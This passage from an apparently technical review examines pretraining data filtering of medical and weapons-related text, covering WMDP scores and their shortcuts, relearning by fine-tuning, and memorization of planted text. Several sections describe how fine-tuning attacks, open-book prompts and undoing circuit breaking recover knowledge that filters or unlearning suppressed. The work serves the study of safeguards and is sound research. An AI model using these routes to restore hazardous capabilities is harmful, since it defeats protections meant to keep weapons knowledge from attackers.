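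One comparison avoids part of this problem by fixing the amount of text removed. Rathi and Radford set several classifiers, with F1 scores from 0.81 to 0.89, to remove exactly 20% of tokens each, and trained models on what was left. Classifiers with higher F1 scores were generally better filters. With the total fixed, the amount of ordinary text removed can change only as much as the amount of medical text removed does, so differences between the models are more likely to reflect how much medical text was left.

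They also varied when filtering begins. Loss masking that started after 40% of training was about ten times less effective than masking from the start. A filter that starts that late misses a bit over 40% of the medical text, all of it at the beginning. Wei and colleagues found that models forget text planted only early in training, so the same amount spread over the whole run might teach a model more.

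### What other tests show on the same models

Rathi and Radford tested their largest models on multiple-choice and open questions. They first fine-tuned the models on 122,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources. This raised accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind from 23% to 66%, so the models could handle the format. The filtered models still scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered models lost a little accuracy on biology, and the researchers saw no effect on other subjects.

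The document-filtered and token-filtered models both scored near chance on the exam questions, even though their slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200. Token filtering lowered scores further on the U.S. licensing questions and on a mixed set of medical questions, but scores near chance have little room to fall. The reliability of these scores depends on the number of questions and training runs. The open-ended questions separated the filters more clearly.

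Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on chat data and asked them medical questions that people commonly search for. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and factually correct. The token-filtered models answered correctly 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model, depending on which of two reported figures is used, and their answers were relevant or coherent three to four times less often. Document filtering reduced answer quality much less.

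When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model explained that it comes from food contaminated with a bacterium. The document-filtered model also linked it to food but named other bacteria and molds as the cause. The model with loss masking attributed it to bullying and social media, and the model with token removal described a problem of cell division. The document-filtered model seems to have learned that botulism is linked to food, perhaps from pages that the filter judged to be about cooking or food safety. A multiple-choice score near chance would not reveal such partial knowledge unless a question happened to ask about it.

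A test that took less compute showed a difference between the filters even on the smallest models. Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to tell neurology text from infectious disease text. At 61 million parameters, the probe did much worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered or document-filtered ones. All of the models did about equally well at telling medical from non-medical text, so that task would not have revealed the residual.

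Glarou and Jaggi trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on the same corpus. They used what they call task loss instead of accuracy, which can stay near chance in small models. Task loss is the loss on the correct answer, averaged over its tokens and measured without showing the model any answer choices. Unlike accuracy, it improves when a model raises the probability of the right answer from one in a million to one in a thousand.

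At 1.03 billion parameters, document filtering raised the medical task loss by 1.27 over the unfiltered baseline, and token filtering raised it by 3.04. On average, the probability of each token in the correct answer therefore fell to 28% of the baseline's (e^−1.27) with document filtering and about 5% with token filtering. The loss on general questions changed by only 0.03 and 0.12, respectively. A continuous measure such as loss can distinguish two filters whose exam scores might both look like guessing. But it can also change without any practical difference, since a model that gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand will still almost never produce it.

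### Relearning medicine from PubMed

Glarou and Jaggi mainly measure how many tokens of PubMed articles a filtered model must be fine-tuned on before its loss on other PubMed articles matches the unfiltered baseline's. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached this point fastest. After document filtering alone, 100,000 to 130,000 tokens were enough at every model size. That is about the length of a novel, and about 0.0005% of the largest model's pretraining tokens.

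The number of fine-tuning tokens needed is a coarse measure. Each step used 40,960 tokens, so 0.10 to 0.13 million tokens is about three steps, and the range across model sizes is less than one step. The number also depends on the optimizer, and with a different one the two smallest models needed 0.27 and 0.19 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned with three seeds but pretrained each model only once.

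It is also several hundred times smaller than the 85 million tokens of biology that the filtered model of Shilov and colleagues needed. The set-ups differ in several ways that could matter. A single fine-tuning step in that study used 260,000 tokens of biology, more than Glarou and Jaggi's models needed in total. Shilov and colleagues tested on Wikipedia biology articles, and their unfiltered baseline had trained on the same kind of text, so a filtered model had to make up for all of that training. PubMed articles are unlike most of FineWeb-Edu, so Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered baseline had little practice with them. A filtered model could catch up partly by learning the style and vocabulary of research papers, which the baseline had seen little of.

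Their results on medical questions fit this explanation. They measured the medical task loss again at the point where each model matched the baseline on PubMed. The table gives the values for models of 521 million parameters, relative to the unfiltered baseline. RMU in the table is an unlearning method, applied after pretraining, that pushes the model's internal representations of medical text toward a random direction. DETER, Glarou and Jaggi's own method, takes one step after every 50 pretraining steps to raise the loss on removed medical documents.

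| Method | Medical task loss before fine-tuning | PubMed tokens needed | Medical task loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | 0.12 million | +1.54 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | 0.18 million | +2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +5.35 | 0.16 million | +1.63 |
| Document filtering with DETER | +5.33 | 1.58 million | +2.32 |

After fine-tuning on 0.12 million tokens, the document-filtered model matched the baseline on PubMed articles, but its answers to medical questions were as poor as before. If 1% of the medical documents got past the filter, the largest model had already trained on more than 20 million tokens of medical text, about 200 times what the fine-tuning added. Another 0.10 million tokens could hardly have supplied the medical knowledge the model was missing.

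Relearning can reveal knowledge that a test score misses, as the RMU row shows. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model appeared to know the least, with a task loss far above the token-filtered model's. After fine-tuning on 0.16 million tokens of research articles, its loss was back to about the level of plain document filtering. RMU had hidden what the model learned from the residual and the rest of the corpus.

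Rathi and Radford saw a similar pattern at 1.8 billion parameters. Their RMU model started with about three times the medical loss of the token-removal model, then improved steeply within a couple of steps. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to match the baseline, and the token-removal model needed 13 times as many. An attacker would therefore need about nine times as many tokens against token removal as against document filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's runs, which used smaller models and a different classifier and optimizer, that ratio was between 1.3 and 2.2.

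A model can need many tokens to relearn medicine even if the filter missed a lot of medical text. The models with document filtering alone and those with DETER trained on the same filtered corpus, including the same missed documents. Yet at 1.03 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens to relearn medicine, and the model with DETER needed 2.09 million. DETER had made the model resist learning medicine, which is useful against an attacker but makes the token count a poor measure of how much medical text remained in the corpus.

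A model that needs few tokens to relearn medicine did not necessarily know the subject already. A model that has learned English, biology and chemistry has most of what it needs to read a medical article, and might learn quickly from the first few even if it had never seen one. To distinguish fast learning from hidden knowledge, an experimenter would have to fine-tune a clean control in the same way. If the control needed as many tokens as the filtered model, the residual would have made no measurable difference to relearning. The closest model to a clean control in these experiments is the token-filtered one, which needed 0.16 to 0.23 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's runs. That is one to three steps more than the document-filtered models needed, too small a difference to show how much of the medical text in the residual the models had absorbed.

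## Weapons-related knowledge near the chance score

Two studies from August 2025 filtered weapons-related text, which is closer to what developers want to remove than Spanish or medicine. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) removed text related to biological weapons from a public web corpus. Both studies tested their models on four-option questions from the same benchmark. Some of the filtered models scored so close to the 25% chance score that the conclusions depend on what a model with no knowledge of the subject would actually score.

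### The WMDP questions and their shortcuts

The benchmark is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced for measuring and removing hazardous knowledge. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The first release had 4,157 questions. The version that *ICCU* (2026) describes has 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

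Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They don't treat a high score as proof of danger, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps.

A model can also score well above 25% without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. When they showed three large models the four answers without the question, the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 if each had guessed at random.

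O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the biology test to block such shortcuts. The robust version drops the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The cloze version computes the probability that the model gives to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. It then corrects for length and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. This method doesn't work for questions with answers such as "all of the above", and removing them leaves 1,076.

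The robust version still leaves some room for shortcuts. The three models' scores without the question correspond to 696, 654 and 638 right answers. Excluding the 405 questions that all three got right, they answered 291, 249 and 233 of the remaining 868 correctly, or 34%, 29% and 27%. A smaller model may be worse at this kind of guessing, but 25% is not a safe estimate of what it would score with no knowledge. Measuring that score would require a clean control, which neither study has.

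### From 33.7% to 30.8%

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full data and one on filtered data. They added examples from a larger pool to the filtered data so that both models saw the same number. At their "medium" model size, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7±0.4% to 30.8±0.4%, with no significant drop on general knowledge, science, code, prose or math.

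They report this as a 33% reduction, which they measure from the 25% chance score:

share of the score above chance that remains = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

Chen and colleagues don't say what the ±0.4 stands for. If it is one standard error and the two errors are independent, the fall of 2.9 points has a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57 points, so the fall itself is clear. The 33% is less precise. The relative error of the ratio is

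√((0.4/5.8)² + (0.4/8.7)²) = 0.083

which is 0.055 on a ratio of 0.67. The reduction is then 33% with a standard error of between 5 and 6 points, and a 95% range of about 22% to 44%. If the ±0.4 is already a 95% range, the reduction lies between about 28% and 39%.

The ±0.4 is probably not sampling error from the limited number of questions. A single pass through n questions at 33.7% accuracy has a standard error of √(0.337 × 0.663 / n), which drops to 0.4 points only at about 14,000 questions, nearly four times as many as WMDP has. The ±0.4 may instead be the spread across repeated runs of the test, for instance with different worked examples in the prompt, or across training runs. If it covers only repeated tests of one pair of models, it leaves out the variation between training seeds, and the fall in accuracy is less certain than ±0.4 suggests.

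The choice of floor changes the result more than any of this. If a model with no weapons knowledge would score 28% on these questions through shortcuts, the same two accuracies give a reduction of 2.9 / 5.7 = 51%. If it would score 30%, the reduction is 78%.

#### Filter thresholds and the two-step filter

Chen and colleagues built their classifier by fine-tuning a small language model on harmful and harmless text. They trained models at several thresholds and plotted the relative WMDP score against the relative score on each harmless test. Each point on a curve shows how much a model lost on a harmless subject, such as chemistry and biology, for a given loss in weapons knowledge. They found that they could trade one loss against the other by moving the threshold, but the math results were too noisy to show a trend. The 33% comes from a threshold of 0.939.

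This trade-off curve can't be converted into a dose-response curve, because neither axis is a dose and Chen and colleagues don't report the share of documents removed or the recall on real text at any threshold. If they picked 0.939 after comparing the results, the 33% is also likely to be a little too high, because the best of several noisy results tends to be partly due to chance.

They had no labelled documents, so they measured the accuracy of their classifiers on synthetic ones. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote the harmful examples by answering WMDP questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. On this set, the fine-tuned classifier had an F1 score of 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions for classifying, reached 0.96, but running it on the whole corpus would have taken too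 much compute.

They therefore also tried a two-step filter that combines the two classifiers, but the resulting model scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which the larger model did so well. That could explain a filter that removes too little, but not a higher score than with no filter. Some of the increase may come from the text that replaced the removed documents, and some may be chance. The two-step filter can hardly have increased the amount of weapons text in the corpus, so small differences in this experiment call for caution.

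### Strong and weak filters in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues come mostly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were ordinary web text. The last 50 billion were for annealing, a final stretch of pretraining on a richer mix of text, with 23% of the tokens from scientific papers. They chose this mix partly to raise the unfiltered baseline's biology score, and they stopped training that baseline once it passed 50% on the public WMDP questions.

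The filter has two stages. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms flags every document that contains at least two of them. A classifier can then review the flagged documents and return some of them to the corpus. The strong filter skips the review and removes everything the blocklist flags, which is 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter removes the same 8.42% of the web documents but uses both stages in the annealing phase, where it removes 4.96%.

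A language model extracted the blocked terms from a collection of biology papers that Li and colleagues compiled for removing hazardous knowledge. That collection includes the papers used to write the WMDP biology questions. The filter therefore closely targets the test and could have a smaller effect on related knowledge outside it.

### One pair of models, four different reductions

The table gives the scores on each version of the test. The last column gives the results of Chen and colleagues' formula for the unfiltered and strongly filtered models.

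| Version of the biology test | Questions | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter | Reduction, strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,273 | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% | 46% |
| Shortcut questions only | 405 | 73.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% | 50% |
| Robust | 868 | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 42% |
| Cloze | 1,076 | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 105% |

The strong filter appears to have removed a bit less than half of the knowledge when measured by the full test, but all of it when measured by the cloze test. The full test score clearly overstates what the filtered model knows, since the model gets 49% on questions that other models can answer without reading them. The cloze score may, however, understate it, because the cloze test is hard. Even Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much more capable model of similar size, scores only 46% on it, against 72% on the full test. A model that knows enough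 to rule out two of the four options when it sees them together could still score near chance on the cloze test.

O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the filtered models did badly only because the filter had removed examples of the multiple-choice format. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, after filtering them with the blocklist. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust test, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

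The same model's score also varies slightly between the paper's tables. The unfiltered model's robust score appears as 42.97%, 43.20% and 43.55%, and the strongly filtered model's as 35.37% and 34.68%. Differences of less than a point between two filters are therefore not meaningful, and variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

A model can also score poorly on knowledge it still has, as the medical models did after RMU. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to some of their models, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. After circuit breaking and an additional round of training against attacks on that activity, the unfiltered baseline scored 24.4% on the cloze test, the same as the strongly filtered model, even though the baseline had trained on all of the target text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text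 quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

A score can also rise although the model has learned nothing true. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with false technical content, then mixed them into the annealing phase of filtered models. They expected the scores to fall further, but on most tests the scores were more likely to rise. They suspect that text that resembled biology helped the models use shortcuts in the questions. The same could happen with the residual of a real filter, which probably contains many documents that use the vocabulary of a subject without teaching much of it.

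### How much target text the blocklist missed

The recall of 98% and precision of 44% that Shilov and colleagues cite for this work describe the blocklist alone, on a labelled test set. The blocklist is the whole of the strong filter, and it is also what the weak filter uses on the web text. The share of all documents that are missed target text follows from these two figures and the share of documents removed:

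missed documents = removed × precision × (1 − recall) / recall

= 8.42% × 0.44 × 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.076%

The web corpus has 410 million documents averaging about 1,200 tokens, so this would be about 310,000 documents and 380 million tokens. However, neither the recall nor the precision holds for web text.

The test set combines 9,782 target documents that are biology papers or rewrites of them with 1,027 target documents from the web. Recall is 98.02% on the papers and rewrites alone and 98.21% with the web documents included, and both figures correspond to about 194 missed documents. The blocklist missed none of the web documents because O'Brien and colleagues had drawn them from text that it had already flagged. So the 98% is the recall on papers like those that supplied the blocked terms, and the recall on forum posts, news articles or lecture notes is unknown.

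The same selection affects the precision. All 6,637 ordinary web documents in the test set had been flagged too, so each one counts as a false alarm, and the 44% precision depends on how many of them the researchers included. The labels give a better estimate. Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, labelled 11% of about 75,000 flagged web documents as target text, although its instructions were to count borderline cases as target text. Examples of what the filter removed from other parts of the data make this low figure believable. They include a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic cut short and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying.

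The table shows how the estimate changes. The 90% recall is an assumption, chosen to show the effect of a blocklist that works less well on web text than on papers.

| Precision | Recall | Target text, share of documents | Missed, share of documents | Missed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (test set) | 98% | 3.8% | 0.076% | 380 million |
| 11% (web labels) | 98% | 1.0% | 0.020% | 100 million |
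| 11% (web labels) | 90% | 1.1% | 0.11% | 530 million |

The residual is therefore uncertain by a factor of at least five. The token counts also depend on the missed documents being of average length, and they leave out the annealing phase, where the papers probably contain a larger share of target text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they never measured the filters on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would be too hard. They infer from the low scores that recall was high enough. That is reasonable for judging the filter, but using it to work out how the score depends on recall would be circular, because the recall was itself inferred from the score.

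### Fine-tuning attacks and open-book questions

O'Brien and colleagues also attacked their models by fine-tuning them on the collection of biology papers for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant throughout the attack as models with the post-training safeguards they tested. As with the medical models, the relearning test showed differences between models with similar quiz scores.

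If about 1% of the web documents are target text, the unfiltered model read some 5 billion tokens of it during pretraining. The attack supplied 6% as much, and half of that was repetition, so it is not surprising that a gap remained. This also makes it plausible that a few hundred million target tokens that the filter missed, scattered over the whole of pretraining, would barely affect the scores. But the comparison between the attack and pretraining is loose, because the attack used a low learning rate and concentrated, expert-chosen papers.

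O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, because WMDP's questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble.

Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of the papers, then asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted this, but none withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. O'Brien later wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone is not enough for models whose weights are public. A closed-book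 score therefore measures only what a model has stored, and a filtered model that has learned general biology can still read and apply a document in its prompt.

### Why the two studies differ

O'Brien called Anthropic's results similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. They agree in direction, and on the full test they are fairly close in size. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* gives a reduction of 46% on all questions and 42% on the robust ones, compared with Anthropic's 33%, which has a 95% range of perhaps 22% to 44%. The impression that one study got halfway to chance and the other reached it comes mostly from the cloze test, which Chen and colleagues did not use.

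The unfiltered model of Chen and colleagues scored only 8.7 points above the 25% chance score, while that of O'Brien and colleagues scored 27.8 points above it. Chen and colleagues don't give the exact size of their model or the mix of WMDP questions, and either could explain its low score. Model size could also change the filter's effect, since Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text had a larger effect on larger models.

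The filters were also built for different purposes. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and their filter took out 8.42% of the web documents, using a blocklist drawn from the literature behind the test. Chen and colleagues looked for a threshold that would preserve the model's useful abilities, and they targeted chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. Their filter may have left more target text in the data, or it may have removed the right text for a broader purpose that the WMDP questions only partly measure. It is impossible to tell which without knowing the recall of both filters on real documents.

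### Four doses in order, but without amounts

The weak and strong filters treat the first 500 billion tokens identically and differ only in the last 50 billion, so they can't be used as two separate doses on a dose-response curve. It is also unclear from the scores which filter left more knowledge, because the model with the weak filter did better on the cloze test (26.8% against 24.4%) and the model with the strong filter did better on the robust test (35.4% against 34.0%).

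The released models include a wider range of filters. EleutherAI's web page for the models, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists scores for filters that are equally strict in both phases. These include the two-stage filter and an extra-weak filter, which removes a document only if the classifier gives it a probability of being target text above 0.5, instead of 0.0105. The extra-weak filter removed only 0.94% of the web documents.

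| Filter in both phases | Robust | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Extra-weak | 38.0% | 29.4% |
| Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% |

On web text, the order of the doses is certain because each filter in the table removes everything the one above it removes, and more. The cloze score falls at every step. Removing less than 1% of the documents produced about 60% of the total fall, so the classifier seems to have found much of the text that mattered most.

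The shape of the curve depends on the share of the data that each filter missed, which is unknown. If 25% is the right floor for the cloze test, the extra-weak filter is at 39, the two-stage filter at 7 and the blocklist at −5 on the 0-to-100 scale used for the four curve shapes. The next table gives two sets of missed shares that would fit these numbers.

| Filter | Response | Missed share if the response is proportional to the dose | Missed share if there is a threshold at 2.4% |
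|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Extra-weak | 39 | 39% | 10% |
| Two-stage | 7 | 7% | 3% |
| Blocklist only | −5 | 2% | 2% |

If about 1% of the web documents are target text, the extra-weak filter could have missed either 10% or 39% of it. Missing 10% would require 94% of the documents it removed to be target text, while missing 39% would require only about 65%. The blocklist is already safe under the threshold curve, but under the proportional curve the text it misses still teaches the model something.

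For the strictest filter, the proportional curve predicts a cloze score of 25.2% and the threshold curve predicts 25.0%, a difference of about two questions out of 1,076. The actual score was 24.4%, eight or nine questions below the proportional prediction. EleutherAI's suite contains only one model for each setting, each trained for about five days on 128 processors, so there are no repeated runs to show how much the score varies by chance. Labelling a random sample of the text that the extra-weak filter kept would take far fewer resources than another training run, and it would rule out at least one of the two columns.

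## Passages and facts planted a known number of times

The weapons filters give the order of the doses but not their amounts. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues know the doses exactly because they planted the text themselves. Each dose is the number of copies of one text in the corpus, from 0 to 256.

### How Wei and colleagues planted the texts

Hubble has eight main models. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. They trained each of the four combinations with and without the planted texts, and call the controls without them standard models.

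The planted material consists of passages, biographies and quiz questions. The passages are 1,000-character extracts from old books and from Wikipedia articles newer than the corpus. Some of the biographies are the opening sentences of European court cases, and others are invented. The invented ones follow a template that gives a person's nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and a random identification code. The quiz questions come from published tests, and most appear with their answers. The copies total 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. Models trained with and without the copies did about equally well on general tests.

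Random assignment matters because much of the text that occurs often in an ordinary corpus, such as open-source licences and code, is easy to predict anyway. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* with T5, a family of Google models that learn by filling in deleted words. T5 was more likely to memorize sequences that occurred 138 to 158 times than those that occurred 159 to 196 times, but most of the sequences in the first group turned out to be mainly blank space.

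With random assignment, the groups differ only in the number of copies and by chance, so a consistent difference in scores is an effect of the copies. The zero group comes from the same books, templates and quizzes as the others, so its scores give a baseline for similar text the model has not trained on. All groups share one model, so the training seed affects them alike, whereas a filtering experiment needs a new model for every dose. The seed can still affect comparisons between Hubble models, because each combination of size, corpus and condition has only one training run.

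Models can learn about the texts in a random zero group, which are never planted, from similar texts that are. The models trained on invented biographies also gave a higher probability to biographies they had never seen, because they had learned the template. The problem was worse on a quiz about ellipsis, the omission of words from a sentence. Many of its questions share a first sentence, and random assignment put some of them in the zero group and their near-duplicates in groups with many copies. The standard models got almost none of these questions right, but the models trained with planted texts got more than half of the never-planted ones right. Wei and colleagues concluded that the quiz was useless for studying the effect of copies. They could notice the problem only because they had standard models to compare with.

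### The curve for each kind of material

Wei and colleagues show most of their curves as plots, but they list numbers for one test on passages, biographies and quiz questions. The test measures how well a model's loss separates planted texts from the zero group. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a text planted, for example, 16 times has a lower loss than a text from the zero group. An AUC of 0.5 means the loss gives no information about which text was in the corpus, and 1 means the planted text always has the lower loss.

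The table gives the AUC for models trained on 500 billion tokens. The passages are from little-read books, the biographies are the invented ones, and the quiz questions are from MMLU, a widely used four-option test of general knowledge.

| Material | Parameters | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 1 billion | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
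| Passages | 8 billion | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Biographies | 1 billion | 0.506 | 0.557 | 0.696 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| Biographies | 8 billion | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Quiz questions | 1 billion | 0.499 | 0.524 | 0.575 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| Quiz questions | 8 billion | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The same calculation on the standard 8-billion-parameter model shows how much of this could be chance. That model saw none of the texts, yet its AUC ranges from 0.459 to 0.545 because some groups happened to get easier texts than others. For the passages planted once, the AUC is 0.539 in the model that trained on them but already 0.522 in the standard model, so a single copy had little visible effect. The biographies planted once show a clearer rise, from 0.489 in the standard model to 0.538 in the model that trained on them.

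At 8 billion parameters, all three kinds of material are clearly above the zero group at four copies. At 1 billion, the biographies are clearly above it at four copies, and the passages and quiz questions at 16. Wei and colleagues tested only a few counts, so the threshold for the passages and quiz questions could be anywhere from 5 to 16 copies.

Other measures give different starting points for similar material. The next table lists the smallest count at which Wei and colleagues report a rise above the zero group.

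| Material | Measure | Smallest count with a reported rise |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | Loss | 4 |
| Wikipedia passages | Exact continuation of the text | 16 |
| One of two sentences with the same meaning | Preference for the planted wording | 4 |
| Questions from three quizzes | Accuracy | 1 |
| Questions on metaphors | Accuracy | More than 16 |

The metaphor questions come last because even the standard models answered over 96% of them correctly, which left little room for copies to improve accuracy. The Wikipedia figures are for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Testing it only for exact continuation would show no effect at four copies, although the loss had already fallen significantly.

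#### Is there a threshold in the number of copies?

The AUC for passages looks like a threshold curve, nearly flat up to four copies and then rising steeply. But the AUC measures how far the loss has fallen compared with how much it varies from text to text, and small falls disappear in that variation. If the losses in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUC can be converted into the size of the fall:

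fall in loss, in standard deviations = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For biographies in the larger model, the fall is 0.14 standard deviations at one copy, 0.55 at four and 1.79 at 16. For quiz questions at the same counts, it is 0.10, 0.46 and 1.51. For passages, it is 0.20 at four copies, 0.87 at 16 and 3.75 at 64. Each fourfold increase in copies multiplies the fall by 3.2 to 4.5, so the fall is close to proportional to the number of copies (a power law with an exponent near 1).

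The calculation is rough, since the spread of the losses probably changes once a model has memorized some of the texts, but it may explain why the smaller model's passages seem to have a threshold. Their AUC at 16 copies is 0.552, which corresponds to a fall in loss of 0.18 standard deviations. If the fall is proportional to the number of copies, it should be 0.046 at four copies, giving an AUC of 0.513. The measured AUC is 0.504, with a standard error of 0.01 if the group has about 1,000 texts and the zero group 2,800, roughly what Wei and colleagues aimed for. The measurement is therefore consistent with both a proportional curve and no effect.

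### Larger models and larger corpora

The larger model needs fewer copies to reach the same level. For passages, its AUC is 0.556 at four copies and 0.732 at 16, while the smaller model needs 16 and 64 copies to reach 0.552 and 0.730. Multiplying the parameters by eight therefore has about the same effect as multiplying the copies by four. The effect of size is a little smaller for biographies and larger for quiz questions.

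If this pattern continues at larger sizes, a number of repetitions that has no detectable effect on a small experimental model could have one on a commercial model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Hubble doesn't test this, because its largest model has 8 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues found that a larger corpus had the opposite effect on nearly all tests. They conclude that what matters is a text's frequency relative to the corpus, but Souly and colleagues found that the absolute count is what matters for planted triggers.

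One likely reason for the weaker memory in the larger corpus is that the model forgets a text while training on unrelated text between copies. Training takes 48,000 steps on the smaller corpus and 238,500 on the larger one, so a text with 64 copies appears about every 750 steps in the smaller corpus and every 3,700 in the larger one.

The comparison shows that corpus size matters, but it doesn't show that only the copies' share of the corpus matters. If only the share mattered, 64 copies in 100 billion tokens would have the same effect as 320 copies in 500 billion. No pair of groups tests this directly, because each planted count is four times the previous one, while the corpora differ by a factor of five. A fivefold larger corpus could cancel out only a twofold or threefold increase in copies.

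### Texts that appear only early or late

In six further runs, Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and put all the planted texts into one part of training. Two models got the texts only in the first or second half, and four got them only in one of the quarters. The team then tested versions of the models saved every 2,000 steps on the texts planted 256 times.

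Memorization of the texts rose while the copies were arriving, peaked at the last copy, and then decayed. The model that received the copies in the first quarter of training forgot the texts over the next 36,000 steps. The model that received them in the last quarter memorized more than a model that received the same number spread over the whole of training.

This matters for corpora that change during training, such as the one O'Brien and colleagues used. A target document that their filter missed in the final annealing phase probably had more effect than one it missed at the beginning. A count of residual documents over the whole corpus would give both the same weight.

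Wei and colleagues measured this decay only in loss and in the preference for a planted wording, not by relearning.

### Training objective and scoring rule

Before Hubble, the standard reference for how memorization grows with repetition was the study by Carlini and colleagues. They gave a model the beginning of a sequence from its training data and counted the sequence as extractable if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. For the GPT-Neo models, the share of extractable sequences rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, from two copies to about 900. GPT-2, trained on other data, completed about 6% of the same sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the extraction they measured came from memorization rather than from text that was easy to predict.

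Their results also show how much the level of the curve depends on the test. A GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the sequences when the prompt had 50 tokens and 65% when it had 450. At 100 copies, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorized only 3.5% of sequences, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion, and T5's figures didn't rise steadily with repetition. The T5 and GPT-Neo tests differed in training data, architecture, training objective and the definition of a memorized sequence, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the different results.

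Tobias von Arx and Tanguy Dieudonné tested the effect of the training objective alone in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters on about 103 billion tokens, 5% of which were the repeated book passages. One model learned in the ordinary way, by predicting each token from those before it. The other learned partly by filling in the middle, a method developers use to train coding models to complete gaps in programs. The training software cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle part to the end, so the model predicts it with the text on both sides as context. Every copy of a book passage was cut at new points, so no two copies were quite the same.

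To test recall, they gave each model 100 tokens of a passage. They counted the next 32 tokens of the passage as extracted if the model gave the full sequence a probability of at least 0.1% when limited to its 40 most likely tokens at each step.

Under ordinary training, the extraction rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies and then began to level off. Under fill-in-the-middle training, it rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies, staying low at small counts but exceeding the rate under ordinary training at the maximum of 128. On a logarithmic axis, only the fill-in-the-middle curve might appear to have a threshold, although both models were trained on the same corpus and did about equally well on general tests.

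#### Why a strict rule can create a bend

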